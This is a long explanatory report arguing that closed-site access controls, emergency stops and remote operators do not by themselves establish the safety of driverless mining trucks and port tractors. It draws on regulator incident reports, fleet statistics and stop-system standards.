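# Emergency Stops and Remote Operators as the Safety Case for Driverless Vehicles on Closed Industrial Sites

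## What is the argument, and where is it used?

Driverless industrial vehicles are haul trucks, dozers, yard tractors and similar machines that work with nobody on board in mines, ports, freight yards and factories. Thousands are already in use, most of them in open-pit mines. The companies that build and run them often argue that these vehicles are safe because outsiders cannot get onto the site, the vehicle can stop at once, and a remote operator can take over. This argument bypasses the hardest question about any self-driving vehicle, which is how well it drives.

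A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For nearly every driverless vehicle on a closed industrial site, the safety case relies partly on site limits, emergency stops and remote operators, and for some vehicles it relies on them almost entirely.

### One trip and one intervention

A terminal tractor is a short truck that pulls container trailers around a port. In July 2025 Fernride, a German developer, began running them with nobody in the cab at a terminal in Muuga, a seaport near Tallinn in Estonia. Muthakana, Westerink-Duijzer and van Stekelenburg (2026), in *Status of CAT in public and private areas*, a Dutch review of connected and automated transport, describe how a trip at an automated terminal works. The terminal operating system, which allocates container moves, orders a move. A second program,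 the fleet manager, turns the order into a mission, picks a route and sends both to a tractor, whose own computer steers and brakes. The tractor collects its trailer, hauls it to the stacks and waits for the next mission. Control room staff follow the fleet on screens that show each vehicle's position, health and battery charge, and they can pause, reroute or take over a tractor.

Most of the time, remote operators only watch. FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe* gives the example of an exception in which a bird blocks the tractor's path. The remote operator then either sends the tractor a simple command or takes full control and drives it on. Fernride's model was one operator for every four tractors, and at the start one operator in Muuga looked after three.

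The terminal is a closed site, meaning a workplace whose operator decides who and what may enter and sets the traffic rules. Driverless vehicles on such a site keep to an autonomous zone, where they may move without a driver. Physical barriers, a digital boundary or both mark the zone's edge. Each vehicle also has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions of place, speed, weather and other traffic for which its developer designed it. For example, Aurora, an American company that put driverless trucks on Texas highways in 2025, limits them to clear weather and to specific stretches of highway and destinations.

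A person triggers an emergency stop with a single deliberate action, on the vehicle or by radio, while the machine triggers a protective stop itself when a sensor, a boundary or a fault check requires it. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) draws on the state regulator's files to describe a near miss involving a protective stop at a Western Australian mine in January 2015. Drivers at the mine had a screen showing each autonomous truck's permission line, the stretch of road the truck was about to use. The driver of a light vehicle approaching an intersection could not find a truck's line on the screen and was zooming out when the truck turned towards the same intersection. The driver braked, the truck's safety system applied all its brakes without a human command, and the two vehicles stopped five to ten metres apart.

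Some developers run the protective stop on its own computer. *Safety for UGVs* (unmanned ground vehicles), from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes a safety monitor that is separate from the rest of the vehicle and slows or stops the vehicle whenever it breaks a safety rule.

Both kinds of stop aim at a safe state, the condition a system should fall back to when something fails. For most vehicles, that means standing still with the brakes on. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, defines it as a state in which all dangerous movement has stopped and the vehicle also obstructs people and other traffic as little as possible.

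Remote work also comes in two forms. In teleoperation, a person steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance through a camera and radio link. In remote supervision, a person watches one or more self-driving vehicles and steps in only when needed. A site can use both at once. At the Heidaigou coal mine in China, an operator in an office uses a joystick to move a 700-tonne shovel and load trucks that drive themselves, according to China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025). One controller of driverless haul trucks, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, said each controller handles about 25 trucks on average, which is too many to drive any of them for long.

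Semi-autonomous dozers combine the two forms in one job. At an Australian mine, the operator teleoperated the first push in each slot, and the dozer then repeated it alone for up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect. One person may supervise four dozers on systems of this type.

### Why a closed site looks easier

Driverless vehicles also run on public roads. According to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles*, Waymo in the United States and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.AI in China dominated commercial robotaxi services in 2025. A closed site changes the burden of proof, which can be heavy on public roads, as Aurora's first months show. Three weeks after its trucks began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston, the company put a human observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer had concerns about prototype hardware.

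A developer on a public road has to show that the vehicle can cope with anyone it meets. *The future of autonomous driving is not on public roads* (2026), a blog post about driverless port tractors, lists city traffic, country lanes, school runs, snow, roadworks, cyclists and pedestrians. These can occur together, and nobody can write down every combination in advance, let alone test them all.

A site operator can at least try to list what a vehicle might encounter. DGUV's starting list for the risk assessment includes people standing, sitting or lying down, a cyclist at 15 km/h, a vehicle at 30 km/h, animals, tools and waste. It gives dimensions for the human figures, based on small adult women, so that test objects can represent them. DGUV says the list is incomplete and each operator must extend it.

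The site operator can also change the surroundings to suit the vehicle, which developers of road vehicles cannot do. DGUV's guidance allows for limits on the number of people, transponders for those who enter, and written instruction repeated at least once a year. It also requires a speed limit low enough for the vehicle to stop before it hits a foreseeable obstacle.

A gate alone does not achieve all this. DGUV sorts company premises into three kinds by who can get in:

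| Kind of premises | Who gets in | What DGUV asks of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible to the public, or equivalent | A mix of people and vehicles like that on a road | Permission for public roads, the same technical standard, or a comparable level of safety |
| Restricted, with limited access | Instructed people and approved vehicles only | Requirements that follow from the site's own risk assessment |
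| Restricted, without access | Normally nobody | The same as for an automated production line |

Ports, depots, quarries and airport aprons usually belong in the middle row. A yard with a barrier and a sign-in desk can still fall into the top row if many kinds of people and vehicles pass through it. KAN's *Automated driving in industrial and trade environments*, an article on the German guidance, explains that the middle row is attractive because controlling access limits the people and objects that the developer has to consider. The vehicle must still detect those that remain, and the limit is weaker where human drivers share the roads. WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the state's code of practice, warns that adding autonomous machines to a manned mine can bring risks that conventional mining does not have.

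### The argument and its five assumptions

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. The site operator decides who and what enters the autonomous zone, so the vehicle meets only a short and known list of people, vehicles and situations.
2. If something goes wrong, the vehicle stops at once, either by itself or because a person stops it.
3. If the vehicle cannot carry on by itself, a remote person takes over.
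4. Therefore the vehicle is acceptably safe on this site, and nobody has to prove how well it drives.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if five further assumptions hold. Each can be false even on a site that has the fence, the stop button and the control room.

- **The site really is controlled.** If contractors, visitors or stray vehicles get in, or if authorised drivers ignore the rules, the vehicle faces situations that its developer never planned for.
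- **A stop arrives in time.** A person or a sensor has to notice the danger, the command has to reach the brakes, and the vehicle has to lose its speed, all within the distance that separates it from whatever is in the way.
- **A stopped vehicle is safe.** A truck that stands on a ramp or across an escape route can still cause harm, and so can one that starts moving again while somebody is climbing into the cab.
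- **A remote person can see and act in time.** A camera may miss what a driver in the cab would have felt or heard, and the operator may be busy with another vehicle.
- **These protections do not fail together.** A network outage can take away the video, the radio stop and the supervisor's map in the same second. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure.

### Substitution and backup

People use the argument to make different claims. The substitution claim is that site limits, emergency stops and remote operators are enough to establish safety, so nobody needs to prove the vehicle's own driving ability. The weaker backup claim is that emergency stops and remote operators only add to protections that are adequate without them.

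Polymath Robotics, which sells driving software for industrial vehicles, has publicly come close to making the substitution claim. The company limits its software to closed environments "since the system will stop immediately if there's trouble", and it names teleoperation as the fallback in hazardous situations. Stopping whenever there is trouble would be dangerous on a motorway, but Polymath assumes it is acceptable on a closed site, which is the third assumption above.

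The sentence comes from a launch announcement, not a safety case, and the announcement also promises software that avoids obstacles. Edge Infrastructure Review reported that the software was meant for the roughly 50 million industrial vehicles in closed environments such as farms and mines. DGUV, however, puts farmland without access restrictions in the same class as premises open to the public.

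A manual from the robot maker Clearpath Robotics requires a trained operator to watch at all times while one of the company's vehicles drives itself, and to use a wireless emergency stop to prevent damage. Safety then depends mostly on that operator's attention and the radio stop button.

DGUV's guidance mostly treats emergency stops and remote operators as a backup. The vehicle itself must detect people, slow down and stop. DGUV also recommends emergency stops, including external ones, even where the law does not require them. It accepts that direct or remote intervention may be necessary where technical protection falls short, but a developer who relied heavily on this allowance would be substituting intervention for the vehicle's own protection.

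The collision rate is *h* × *v* × *s*, where *h* is the number of dangerous encounters per truck-hour, *v* is the chance that the truck's own driving fails to deal with one, and *s* is the chance that the stops and remote operators then fail as well. Closing the site lowers *h*, while stops and remote operators lower *s*. Anyone who makes the substitution claim has left *v* unproved, so they must treat it as 1 and show that *h* × *s* is small enough. The backup claim requires *h* × *v* to be small enough before the stops and remote operators are counted.

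In an invented example, fifty trucks each run 6,000 hours a year and have one dangerous encounter per 100 hours, which makes 3,000 encounters a year. If stops and remote operators fail once in a thousand times, relying on them instead of the trucks' own driving gives three collisions a year. Trucks whose own driving fails once in ten thousand encounters would have 0.3 collisions a year with no backup, and 0.0003 with it if the failures are independent. If one in ten of the trucks' own failures also disables the stop, for instance because both depend on the same wrong map, the figure rises to 0.03, a hundred times higher, although every component is as reliable as before.

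### Where the vehicles work

Haul trucks in surface mines are the largest group, and older counts of them are far out of date. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, about two-thirds of them in Australia. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reports 5,684 in July 2026, about two-thirds of them in China. S&P Global (2023) and Mining Technology published GlobalData's counts for the years between.

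| Date | World | China | Australia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | no figure | 706 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | no figure | 975 | S&P Global |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 | Mining Technology |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 | Mining Technology |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | no figure | GlobalData |

The 2026 total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, so fewer than that run without one. Mining Technology's 2025 article forecast close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but the count passed that mark within a year. China accounts for about 1,750 of the roughly 1,850 trucks added between July 2025 and July 2026.

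Open-pit coal mines in China had only 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 but over 4,000 by 2025, according to China National Coal Association figures quoted in *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, by the Xinhua reporters Chen, Cheng and colleagues. The 2025 figure is nearly twice GlobalData's mid-2025 count for all Chinese surface mines, though the two figures probably cover different things.

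Suppliers publish their own totals. Gonzalez (2026), in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, reported that the Chinese company CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks. Edstrom (2026), in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, gives a figure of more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks running the system of CiDi's competitor EACON. Rollins, in the trade magazine Skillings, reports more than 1,000 trucks for Komatsu and nearly 700 for Caterpillar, and warns that such figures mix shipments with trucks in service.

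The machines vary widely in payload. China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025) describes 100 electric trucks at the Yimin coal mine that carry 90 tonnes each at up to 50 km/h. CCE Online News reported that Komatsu's thousandth autonomous truck, which went to Nevada Gold Mines in April 2026, carries 290 tonnes.

In July 2025, Canada had 344 autonomous haul trucks and Chile had 208. The Salobo copper mine in Brazil has since started running 19, and Pitts, also in Skillings, reports 33 converted trucks at the Bagdad mine in Arizona. Conversion is also common in Australia. *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes.

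Despite this growth, driverless machines are still a small part of mining. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, puts autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely driven equipment together at 4.2% of mining machines of the main types.

Ports have used driverless vehicles the longest, but their fleets of the newer kind are much smaller. Rotterdam has had automated guided vehicles since about 1993. These are cabless carriers that often follow transponders in the ground, and they need expensive changes to the terminal. Newer tractors carry more of their own sensors and can share the road with human drivers. Felixstowe in England had 34 of them by January 2026 and has since expanded the fleet. A Rotterdam terminal has committed to 30, due to start work in 2027. A port in Thailand has used six since 2020 and plans for 100.

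The company ISEE has run autonomous trucks commercially in American freight yards since February 2024. At a factory of the food company Aviko, a vehicle detects obstacles and carries pallets along predefined routes to a nearby cold store. Muthakana and colleagues do not count the Aviko vehicle as fully autonomous, and they say fleets of the newer cabless vehicles number in the tens.

### Remote driving first, or onboard safety first

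Fernride began with teleoperation as an intermediate step towards autonomy, testing remotely driven yard tractors at a DB Schenker site in Tilburg, in the Netherlands. In Muuga the software does the routine driving and the remote operator handles exceptions. In 2025 the company planned to increase the number of tractors per operator from four to six in 2026 and eight by 2027. With each increase, the safety case depends less on the operator and more on the vehicle. An argument that relies on the attention of an operator driving one tractor does not hold for an operator who has eight and can only answer calls.

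Outrider, an American developer of autonomous yard trucks, presents its trucks as an alternative to remote operation. According to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*, they work independently among human drivers and pedestrians, "unlike teleoperated solutions", and an onboard safety system detects hazards and stops the truck. By then, the company had made hundreds of thousands of autonomous trailer moves over years of operating with drivers and safety observers. It planned its first driverless deployments of the new system for the second half of 2025.

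Outrider and Fernride do differ, but less sharply than their marketing suggests. Muthakana and colleagues describe a mission centre at Outrider's deployments, where people watch the fleet and teleoperate a truck when its software cannot proceed. Fernride holds a certificate from the German testing body TÜV SÜD that covers the vehicle, sensors, computers and software, so its safety case does not rest on the remote operator alone. The two differ most when the radio link drops. By Outrider's account, its truck should still detect a pedestrian and stop. A Fernride tractor under direct remote control at that moment loses its driver, so the pedestrian's safety depends on what the tractor can do by itself.

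## What does closing the site remove, and what still gets in?

Closing a site keeps out the public, which removes much of what makes public roads hard for a driverless vehicle. The people who water the haul roads, refuel the machines, inspect the pit and repair breakdowns still go in. The first of the argument's five assumptions, that the site is controlled, therefore depends mostly on how well the site operator manages these authorised workers.

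### How an operator controls a site

The site operator checks who comes in at the gate, trains people in the site's rules and issues permits to those who may drive near the machines. Contractors and visitors without the training go in with an escort.

The autonomous zone has its own boundary inside the site. Miners build banks of earth, known as berms, bunds or windrows, along the haul roads and across side roads, so that vehicles can enter only at a few signposted points. WorkSafe WA also asks mine planners to consider separate roads for manned light vehicles, the pick-ups and four-wheel drives that carry crews around a mine. *Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet from the NSW Resources Regulator, which oversees mine safety in New South Wales, names five critical controls against collisions with autonomous equipment. A control is critical if its failure would sharply raise the risk even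 if the others held. Two of the five, the layout of the mine and the separation of people from machines, take effect before any sensor has to detect anything.

A digital boundary does a similar job in software. The operator draws the zone on a map as a polygon, and the vehicle keeps comparing its own position with the edge. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on boundary control for ground vehicles in places such as mines, ports and warehouses, uses the signed distance *d* from the vehicle to the edge. This distance is positive inside the polygon, zero on the line and negative outside. Controllers of this family check each steering and speed command before the vehicle carries it out. They predict the distance one time step ahead and accept the command only if

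*d*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *d*(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the vehicle may close in on the edge. With γ at 0.1, a vehicle 20 metres from the edge may come at most 2 metres closer in the next step, and a vehicle 5 metres away at most half a metre. If a command breaks the condition, the controller replaces it with the nearest command that meets it. The vehicle can approach the line but cannot cross it, provided that the prediction is right. A wet road or a heavy load can make the prediction wrong, and the paper adds a neural network that learns to correct the model of how the vehicle moves.

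The calculation does not check the polygon's position, so if somebody draws it in the wrong place, the controller will keep the vehicle inside the wrong area just as reliably.

Boundaries can also keep trucks out of an area where people are working. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes a Western Australian mine where crews in light vehicles locked an "active mining area" in the control system, and the driverless trucks then stayed out of it.

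Within these boundaries, the control system assigns lanes by giving each truck a permission line and keeping other trucks off that stretch of road until that truck has gone through.

Manned vehicles in the zone carry a beacon that broadcasts their position, as well as the screen that shows drivers the permission lines. The control system draws an avoidance boundary around each manned vehicle, and a truck brakes if the boundary touches its lane. A vehicle without a beacon has no avoidance boundary and appears on nobody's screen. The truck can then avoid it only with its own sensors and software, which the substitution claim leaves unproved.

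### Who and what remains

Closing the site keeps out cyclists, schoolchildren and drivers who don't know its rules, unless the gate fails. The site operator knows which types of vehicle are there and roughly how many. It builds the roads, so its map can include all of them, and it can stop work in weather that the trucks cannot handle.

People still enter the areas where driverless machines work, and the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines introducing these machines, lists the work that brings them there. Inspectors check the workplace and the machines, maintenance crews make repairs, and road crews maintain the surface. Operators of manned machines change over during the day, and service vehicles come and go. The regulator tells mines to assume that contact with an autonomous machine could kill a person, or several people if a group is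 there.

Water carts and graders are a special case because operators cannot keep them on separate roads from the trucks. Their job is to maintain the haul roads, which are mostly unsealed. The roads need water to keep the dust down and a grader to clear spilled rock and level the ruts.

In August 2025, the workers' union and the mining company BHP publicly disagreed about whether autonomous trucks still exposed people to danger at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine. One truck had hit a shovel, and another had overturned the week before. The union, which has often criticised BHP, reported no injuries. According to Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025), the head of the union said that workers no longer drive the trucks but still do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining roads. BHP replied that it had "totally eliminated" the exposure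 of people while material moves in the open pit. Both the union and BHP could be right if the mine clears the trucks from a road before each crew starts work there, but then the crew's safety depends on somebody clearing them every time.

The ground also changes as excavators advance and dumps grow, and rain or an overfilled water cart can make a ramp slippery. In July 2026 an autonomous truck climbing a switchback at about 12 km/h hit a rock about one metre by two, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reported Incidents* (2026). The impact damaged the truck's ladder and platform. About twelve weeks earlier, the government had recorded a rock fall that broke through an earth bank and spread onto a haul road.

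Pascoe and colleagues compared incidents at one mine and found that the most common hazard for manned trucks involved the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the haul road, including objects lying on it. A driver who sees a rock steers round it and radios for a grader. Without drivers, the mine has to find the rock some other way, often by sending someone in.

### The intersection that existed only in the control system

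In August 2014 a driverless truck hit a manned water cart at an open pit in Western Australia. The state regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes the collision in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

Autonomous trucks were hauling waste rock on the night shift when a control room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under the bucket of an excavator on the pit floor. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but no sign or marking on the ground showed drivers of manned vehicles that trucks might turn there.

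The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck's assigned path, and tried to move clear after realising where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart in its path, but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not respond in time to prevent the collision. The truck was significantly damaged and the cart driver had minor injuries.

The cart was on that road to do a job, so a better gate would not have prevented the collision. It carried a screen that could display the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path at the time. The regulator, WorkSafe WA, named three direct causes: the two paths crossed, somebody had released the loop for use without marking the intersection on the ground or telling people about it, and the truck could not stop in time. It found that, underlying these causes, the mine's procedures for planning and assigning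 roads in the control system were inadequate.

The trucks and the drivers were in effect using different maps of the same pit. The loop may have been exactly where the planners wanted it, but it was still dangerous because the people on the road did not know about it. A year later, the state's code of practice listed the failure to turn a virtual intersection into a physical one among the risks of autonomous mining. An operator could guard against this by setting the control system not to release a new road until someone on site confirms that the signs are up, though this works only if that person looks before confirming.

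### Encroachments, locks and wrong boundaries

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed the 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks that the Western Australian regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021. In the most common type, a manned vehicle crossed a truck's permission line and the truck braked. They counted 18 such encroachments, by dozers, graders, water carts, service vehicles and light vehicles. In seven, the vehicles collided.

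The summaries cover incidents serious enough to report and may omit a truck that stops with 50 metres to spare, so seven out of 18 is not the chance that an encroachment ends in a collision. The figures do show that encroachment happened regularly at working mines and that the truck's brakes did not always prevent a collision.

The screens in the manned vehicles could mislead or distract drivers as well as help them. In March 2016 a water cart driver saw an autonomous truck on the screen, judged there was enough room and drove on. The truck braked, its wheels locked, and the two vehicles made contact. In June 2019 another water cart driver, facing the glare of a lighting tower at night, misread a truck's position on the map display and stopped three metres from it. In December 2014 a light vehicle and a truck stopped about four metres apart. The light vehicle's driver had been concentrating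 on the screen, which sat between the front seats, away from the view of the road.

Beacons can also be slow to start broadcasting a vehicle's position, as an incident involving two driverless trucks showed in October 2018. One had stopped on a ramp, and the mine opened a single lane so that others could pass. A worker who came to recover the stopped truck started it and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting, and nothing in the cab warned the worker of the delay. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that every component had worked as intended.

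Other incidents began with a mistake in the control system's data. In May 2018 a mine updated the digital boundary of an autonomous drill so that the drill could move to another part of its pattern, but the new boundary was wrong. The drill followed it across a line of cones into an area where people were operating a manned drill. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres away. The cones were in the right place, but they could not stop the drill because its boundary was set in software.

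At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, driverless trucks drove into active mining areas because crews in light vehicles had forgotten to lock the areas or had not pressed the button properly. The system kept trucks out of locked areas as designed, but it relied on busy people remembering to lock each one.

In the control room, a controller watching 25 trucks may have only one "builder" to help, a colleague who sets up roads and work areas in the system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that routine requests for access to the site interrupt this work, which needs long concentration. Careful drivers ought to ask for access, but each request could lead the builder to make a mistake in the map.

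### Drivers who expect the truck to stop

Protective measures can also change how people behave around driverless vehicles. In January 2018, an autonomous truck at a Western Australian pit was turning right at an intersection when a light vehicle approached from the opposite direction. The truck detected the risk and stopped, but the light vehicle carried on through the intersection, less than ten metres from the truck. The pit permit required the light vehicle's driver to give way. The driver did not stop, make an emergency call or tell a supervisor, and the incident came to light through recordings.

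Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think it unlikely that a driver could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. They favor over-trust as the explanation, meaning that the driver went through on purpose, believing that autonomous trucks always stop. This is an inference from a single incident, since nobody published the driver's own account. But it is plausible, because workers who see trucks brake for them every day have good evidence that the next truck will brake too.

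Over-trust is dangerous on days when the truck cannot stop in time. Ten of the 53 summaries describe autonomous trucks that lost traction on wet roads, in one case shortly after a water truck had passed. A driver who crosses in front of a truck on a slippery ramp is relying on brakes that may only make the truck slide. In terms of the collision rate *h* × *v* × *s*, over-trust raises *h*, the number of dangerous encounters, because people know that *s*, the chance that the stop fails, is low. A safety case that multiplies a low *s* by an *h* measured before the trucks arrived will therefore underestimate the collision rate.

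### Recent entries into active zones

These Western Australian cases are at least five years old, and mines have had time to learn from them. The Canadian province of British Columbia provides more recent evidence, publishing a line or two each week on every reported mine incident. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for mid-October 2025 includes a worker who entered an active autonomous zone without setting up an exclusion zone or a proper lockout, the procedure that stops anyone from starting a machine. At least six related incidents had followed by August 2026.

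| Week of the summary | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13–19 October 2025 | A worker entered an active zone without lockout or exclusion zones |
| 3–9 November 2025 | An unauthorised vehicle entered a zone without the required layers of protection |
| 22–28 December 2025 | A lubrication worker boarded an autonomous truck without the required protection |
| 16–22 February 2026 | A contractor under escort drove in a zone without the appropriate controls |
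| 27 April–3 May 2026 | An unauthorised vehicle entered a zone without the required layers of protection |
| 22–28 June 2026 | A light vehicle entered the path of a loaded truck at an intersection, and the truck stopped about 3 metres away |
| 10–16 August 2026 | A light vehicle entered a zone without the required layers of protection |

The summaries do not include mine names or causes, and only the June entry includes a distance. Most of the other incidents may have happened far from any truck. The entries do show that such incidents have continued past the technology's early years. The February case is especially awkward for site operators because the contractor had an escort, the usual remedy for people who do not know the rules.

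Several "layers of protection" can fail for the same reason. A driver who strays into a zone has probably not asked for access, has no beacon and does not know the give-way rules, so only the truck's own sensors are left.

There are fewer published cases from ports and warehouses, but they point to the same conclusion. In December 2020, Forkliftaction's *Auckland port automation failure* reported that Ports of Auckland in New Zealand had halted its 27 automated machines after one of them jumped a concrete barrier and hit a shipping container. The machine was a 70-tonne straddle carrier, a tall vehicle that carries containers between its legs. In the United States, a laser-guided vehicle crushed a warehouse worker to death with its forks, according to a preliminary alert from the Washington State FACE Program, *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*. The programme, which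 investigates deaths at work, advised employers to insist that workers follow the safety procedures every time, and to check with refresher training and spot checks. Although the warehouse was enclosed, this advice was about how the people inside it behave.

Some ports do not have separate roads for driverless vehicles. The newer driverless tractors at Felixstowe can share roads with human drivers, so their operators depend more on lane rules and the tractors' own detection than operators at a mine with separate roads would.

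### Physical, digital and procedural barriers

The cases above involve three kinds of barrier that fail in different ways.

| Barrier | Examples | Whom it restrains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Earth banks, fences, separate roads | Anyone, whether or not they know the rules | A machine out of control goes over it, rock breaks through it, or the pit moves on and nobody rebuilds it |
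| Digital | Keep-in polygons, locked areas, beacons | Only machines connected to the system | Somebody draws the line in the wrong place, forgets to lock the area or drives in without a beacon |
| Procedural | Permits, escorts, radio calls, give-way rules | Only people who know the rules and follow them | Somebody forgets, misunderstands or takes a short cut |

A separate road is the best of these where the site has room for one, because it removes encounters without anyone having to act during the shift. Digital boundaries are easy to move and trucks follow them without fatigue, but a pick-up with no beacon can drive across one. Procedures are the most flexible option and the weakest. At a New South Wales mine, a procedure was meant to keep manned machines out of the slots where semi-autonomous dozers were working, but in 2019 a dozer and an excavator collided.

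The distinction is less firm than it looks in the table, because people have to maintain the physical and digital barriers too. After a blast or a change of route, somebody has to rebuild the bank, redraw the polygon, put up the signs and tell the next shift. Keeping a site closed therefore depends on people following procedures every shift, and the site can become less safe without any visible change to the fence.

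Suppose, as an invented example, that vehicles and crews enter the autonomous zone of a mine 120 times a day, or 43,800 times a year. If people follow the entry procedure 999 times out of 1,000, about 44 entries a year still go wrong. Suppose that drivers also forget their beacon once in 100 entries. If the two lapses were independent, a vehicle with neither permission nor beacon would enter about once every two years. If every driver who skips the permission also lacks a beacon, as a lost contractor would, this would happen about 44 times a year, and an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the number by a factor of 100. Most of those 44 entries would meet no truck, but each would take place without the protections that the safety case relies on.

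### Can a site enforce its rules?

Operators can fairly reply that a mine manager can train every driver each year and ban a careless one the same day, which a road authority cannot do. Regulators also expect written rules. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code of practice last updated in August 2026, covers traffic management plans, haul road design and road maintenance. Most importantly, a mine with autonomous trucks has records that the police lack. The driver who cut through the intersection in January 2018 told nobody, but the mine still found out about the near miss, which would probably have gone unrecorded on a public road.

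The reply is right that rules on a well-run site are probably kept far better than rules on a road. But a substitution claim also needs a figure for how often the site's rules fail, and the record of mines in general is not encouraging. The New South Wales regulator recorded 783 adverse vehicle interactions at surface mines over five years, about three a week, according to The Coalface's *A New Direction to Improve Safety*. The regulator's chief inspector of mines called the frequency "unacceptably high". In response, the regulator published a technical guide (NSW Resources Regulator, 2025) that sets out layers of defence, from mine design through traffic rules to technology, so that safety doesn't depend on any single rule. WorkSafe WA's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction* also says that mines report such incidents "too frequently".

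Those counts also cover mines with human drivers, and neither regulator states how many trips passed without trouble, so the counts cannot show whether a particular site with autonomous trucks is well controlled. Individual cases better explain why enforcement has limits. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a night shift on which supervisors, whose job includes making others follow the rules, drove a light vehicle into a controlled area without following the entry procedure. An empty truck had just come through the single lane, so they assumed it was safe to go in for a brief inspection. As they were leaving, a loaded truck with a human driver hit their vehicle at about 20 km/h.

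People also enter areas they have good reason to fear. Few boundaries on a mine matter more than the one around explosives that are ready to fire, yet in June 2026 the Government of British Columbia recorded a light vehicle that had breached a loaded blast zone, and in August a dozer did the same. In November 2025 a worker walked into the exclusion zone of an active water cannon. Nobody gains from such entries. They are ordinary lapses on sites where hundreds of people make thousands of routine decisions.

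Because lapses are certain, it is useful for an operator to know how many there are, and autonomous sites have an advantage in counting them. The system can log each time a truck brakes because an avoidance boundary touches its lane, and the operator can divide the total by the hours the trucks have worked. This gives a lower bound for *h*, which can replace the assumption that a closed site has hardly any encounters. It is only a lower bound because the log misses every vehicle that enters without a beacon and meets no truck. Those vehicles are found only if somebody on the ground notices and reports them.

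## How does a remote stop work, and how far does the vehicle travel first?

People and vehicles do get into the path of driverless machines, so the argument depends heavily on its second assumption, that the vehicle can be stopped in time. A remote stop begins when somebody notices a danger and ends when the vehicle comes to rest, and any delay in between adds to the distance travelled. A truck at 40 km/h covers 11 metres a second, so a half-second delay at that speed adds more than five metres.

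### From the button to the brakes

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the international safety standard for autonomous mining machines, requires a way to stop every such machine from a safe distance. An all-stop lets a control room operator halt every machine under their control. A remote stop is a portable device with a button that halts every machine within a set range of the person carrying it. The standard requires an all-stop wherever a remote control room supervises the machines, and a remote stop only where the risk assessment shows a need. The current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024, keeps both rules.

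Suppose a road worker with a portable device sees a truck heading for a broken-down pick-up. The stop takes five steps:

1. The worker realises that the truck is not going to stop by itself and presses the button.
2. The device sends a stop message by radio.
3. A receiver on the truck checks that the message is undamaged and addressed to this truck.
4. The receiver signals the onboard safety controller, which commands the brakes.
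5. Brake pressure builds up and the truck slows to a standstill.

A stop from the control room takes the same steps, except that the message crosses the site's network first.

The electronic steps are fast. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a wireless stop system from industrial parts around a walking robot at Siemens and measured each part of its response time. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, takes 11 milliseconds. The safety controller's input and processing take up to 50 milliseconds, the radio up to 39 and reception on the robot up to 20. The total is about 0.12 seconds at most, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Although a truck differs from a walking robot, the electronics of an industrial wireless stop are similar, and the slow steps on a truck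 are the person's reaction and the braking.

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the definitions from NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards. The general emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, whose first edition was ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop.

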